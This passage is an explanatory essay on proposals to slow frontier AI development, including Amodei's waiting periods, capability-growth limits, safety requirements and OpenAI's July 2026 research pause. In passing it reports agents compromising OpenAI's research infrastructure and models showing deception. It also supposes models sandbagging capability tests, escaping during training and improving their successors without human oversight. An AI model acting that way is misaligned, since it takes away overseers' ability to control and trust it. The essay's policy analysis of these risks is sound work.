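OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that without early groundwork, companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

Pachocki went further on 6 September, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared minimum safety standards.

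Six days later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access, democratic countries would limit the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the call within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

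Amodei has come to see value in slowing AI development. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models do show problems such as deception. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could let researchers greatly reduce the risk, if they used the time well.

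### Waiting periods

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier companies. Its most original part is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen this period. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people intervening or understanding the process.

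A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because the company can keep doing research with its previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days costs

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

With *s* = 2, the company spends 60 days on research that the new model would have finished in 30, so it loses 30 days.

| The new model makes research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
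|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows research only a little while each model is slightly better at research than the last, but it slows research much more in an intelligence explosion. It also sets a minimum length for each round of improvement, so a company with a 90-day wait could complete at most four rounds a year. Ord's theorem implies that capability could then never reach infinity in finite time, although it could still grow dangerously fast.

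Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait than the recommended 60 to 90 days. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though Parekh notes that it may still use the model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

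The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's offer to wait with each new generation of Claude absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI passes the point of no return after six more generations, the waits would delay that point by 84 days. This overstates the delay, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. If each new model doubled the pace of research and the old one kept working, the delay would be 42 days.

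Fourteen days is also too short for an outside review like METR's, since its fastest review of an Anthropic report took about a month. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow enough time for one. But the law would need to define "significantly greater capabilities", or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements to a model it already uses.

### Limits on growth and safety requirements

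Governments could instead limit how much capability may rise each year. For example, they could allow the best models to gain 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate before April 2024. Starting from 174 in November 2026, models could then reach 194 in spring 2029. At the recent rate of 20 points a year, they would get there in November 2027. The limit would add a year and a half, about as much time as Amodei hopes for.

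The index is too imprecise for this purpose. Astra's score has varied by 3 points, which would be more than four months of permitted growth. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new capability measure based on perplexity, which normally measures how well a model predicts text. Such a measure doesn't run out of hard questions, but it could miss abilities that a model gains from reinforcement learning.

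A safety requirement makes the length of a delay depend on evidence instead of a set date. Pachocki wants governments to turn voluntary policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, into standards that companies must meet before they continue development. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Amodei's November outline similarly includes capability thresholds that would block the training or use of a model unless safety and security had improved to match. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had proposed a power to block releases. Under the November outline, government testers or licensed third parties could also stop internal training. This matters because a model can help build its successor, or escape during training, before it is released.

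If companies had to solve their safety problems before continuing development, one that solved them quickly would not be delayed. But there are still no settled methods for judging whether a company has solved them. If regulators demand proof that nobody can supply, the requirement becomes a pause with no end date, and if they accept weak evidence, dangerous models will pass.

### Compulsory reporting and international agreements

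Governments could use companies' reports to decide when to act, although reporting doesn't itself slow development. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, which would help outsiders estimate *r*, and how they decide to give an AI system a larger role in research. Because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking, they argue that governments should prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence appears. OpenAI also thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

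National rules don't cover foreign competitors. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a coordinated pause that other developers could verify, without committing anyone to use it now. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, sets out a plan for countries to slow AI development together and check each other's compliance. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described *AI 2027*, by contrast, as a forecast.

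An option to pause AI development is easier to agree on than a pause, because nobody gives up much until the option is used. Governments would also have to set it up before an emergency. If they started designing inspections only after an intelligence explosion had begun, they might need years to agree on them.

### What OpenAI's pause changed

OpenAI has published the best data on what happens when a company restricts its own research. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down its container service, which runs the isolated software environments used in training. It then restored the service with significant new restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Other research continued. Some of the interrupted work resumed under stronger controls, while the rest stayed paused.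 Until 6 August, most of the computing used for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted Astra to research environments with higher security, because of early evidence that the model might have reached the company's Critical level for cyber attack. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

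These percentages imply an overall drop of roughly 2%. If Astra-class work started with 100 chips, it lost 59. Other models gained 85% of those, or about 50. That was a 17.2% increase, so they must have started with about 290. The total therefore fell from about 390 to about 380.

A rule that restricts one model can make that model much harder to use while barely reducing the amount of research. A company may learn from experiments on other models and later apply the results to the restricted one, or use them to train its successor. To slow AI progress as a whole, a rule would have to cover every model above some level of capability, or the total compute a company uses for research. Even fixing that total would slow progress without stopping it, because better algorithms would let the company do more with the same chips each year.

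OpenAI's restriction still served its purpose, which was to keep a model with dangerous hacking skills in a secure place. Moving chips to weaker models did not undermine that. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says the data measure what a restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. A company that resented a restriction would probably look harder for ways around it.

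The data cover only one week and only reinforcement learning, and other teams might have used more chips that week anyway. OpenAI considers the pattern consistent with substitution, and says that researchers described finding other uses for the chips. The figures also don't measure how much progress the company lost, since an experiment on an older model may be worth less than one on Astra.

### Competitors who keep going

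Slowing down has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both will then race and end up worse off than if they had both slowed down. Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone.

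A company that stops development alone can delay more capable models only until the next company catches up. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, a leader that stopped for a year would probably delay the most capable models by only a few months.

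Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). On this view, the direct delay is only part of the benefit, because governments would find it hard to ignore a leading company that gave up its business out of fear. Amodei also thinks that one company's example can change others, through what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He admits that staying in the lead makes the example more powerful but also speeds up the field. Nobody has tested whether stopping would influence competitors more than leading does.

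Agreement among American companies would remove part of the problem, but Amodei puts their lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, less than the year or two he hopes to gain. The United States would therefore have to let China catch up, reach an agreement with it or slow it down too. Amodei proposes both talks and strict controls on exports of AI chips. These could conflict, because China may be less willing to accept limits on its AI from a country that is trying to keep it behind.

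In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Musk would never agree to one. Three months later, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but endorsing one doesn't commit him to anything. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that at the end of November, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for Gemini's latest gains and, at about the same time, joined Anthropic and OpenAI in asking for strict limits.

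### Defence and delayed benefits

Pachocki's best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems. The smarter models could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is not circular if attackers will get such systems whatever the defenders do, but it is much weaker if a slowdown would hold attackers back too.

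The need for AI in cyber defence is a stronger argument against halting training than against a waiting period, because a company can use a new model to find security flaws while it waits to use it for capability research. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's own models found many of them. Postponing its next model also let the company move staff to this work.

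Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI speeds up medicine. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. As a rough illustration, suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the about 60 million deaths that occur each year. Each year of delay would then result in 6 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so a one-year delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points. The people who worry most about extinction would consider that a small reduction, but a delay might not reduce the risk at all if companies don't use it for safety work.

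### Who would control the pace

In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are meant to restrain. Amodei acknowledges that the company's support for regulation has drawn this charge. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a new competitor cannot, and an agreement among competitors to slow down can resemble a cartel. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. His proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would protect small firms but not a well-funded newcomer about to catch up.

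The political scientist Dave Karpf shares the suspicion but doesn't use it to argue against regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. His objection supports stronger rules written by outsiders. Amodei's motives matter less if a regulator can adopt a good proposal and change the parts that favour Anthropic.

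Regulators could abuse their power too. A government able to block training could punish a company it disliked or keep the best models for its own army and police. In Amodei's plan, the agency's freedom to lengthen waiting periods substantially is the part most open to such abuse. But governments can intervene even if no law is passed. Axios reports that the discovery of Mythos's hacking skills in April pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry. Legal powers with published criteria, independent testers and a right of appeal would be harder to misuse than informal pressure.

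Any of these rules would also need inspectors who can tell whether companies obey. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a waiting period restricts what a company does with one model inside it. An inspector measuring only OpenAI's total chip use in August would have seen almost no change after the company restricted Astra. Amodei therefore regards embedded evaluators, like the METR staff now working inside Anthropic, as the key to verification. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

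It is harder to imagine American inspectors with that access in a Chinese laboratory, or Chinese inspectors in an American one, because both governments would worry about espionage. They could more easily monitor chips and electricity use, but this monitoring would suit a limit on total compute better than a waiting period. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated the barriers to controlling the technology. So far, the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier to agree on than inspections.

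American law is unlikely to change soon. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described consensus on federal regulation that year as almost unimaginable, and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. The White House has since backed steps similar to embedded evaluators in an accord on superintelligence. But Amodei's November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). For now, the pace of development depends mostly on voluntary decisions. Anthropic plans to begin training its next generation of models in January 2027 unless it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security.
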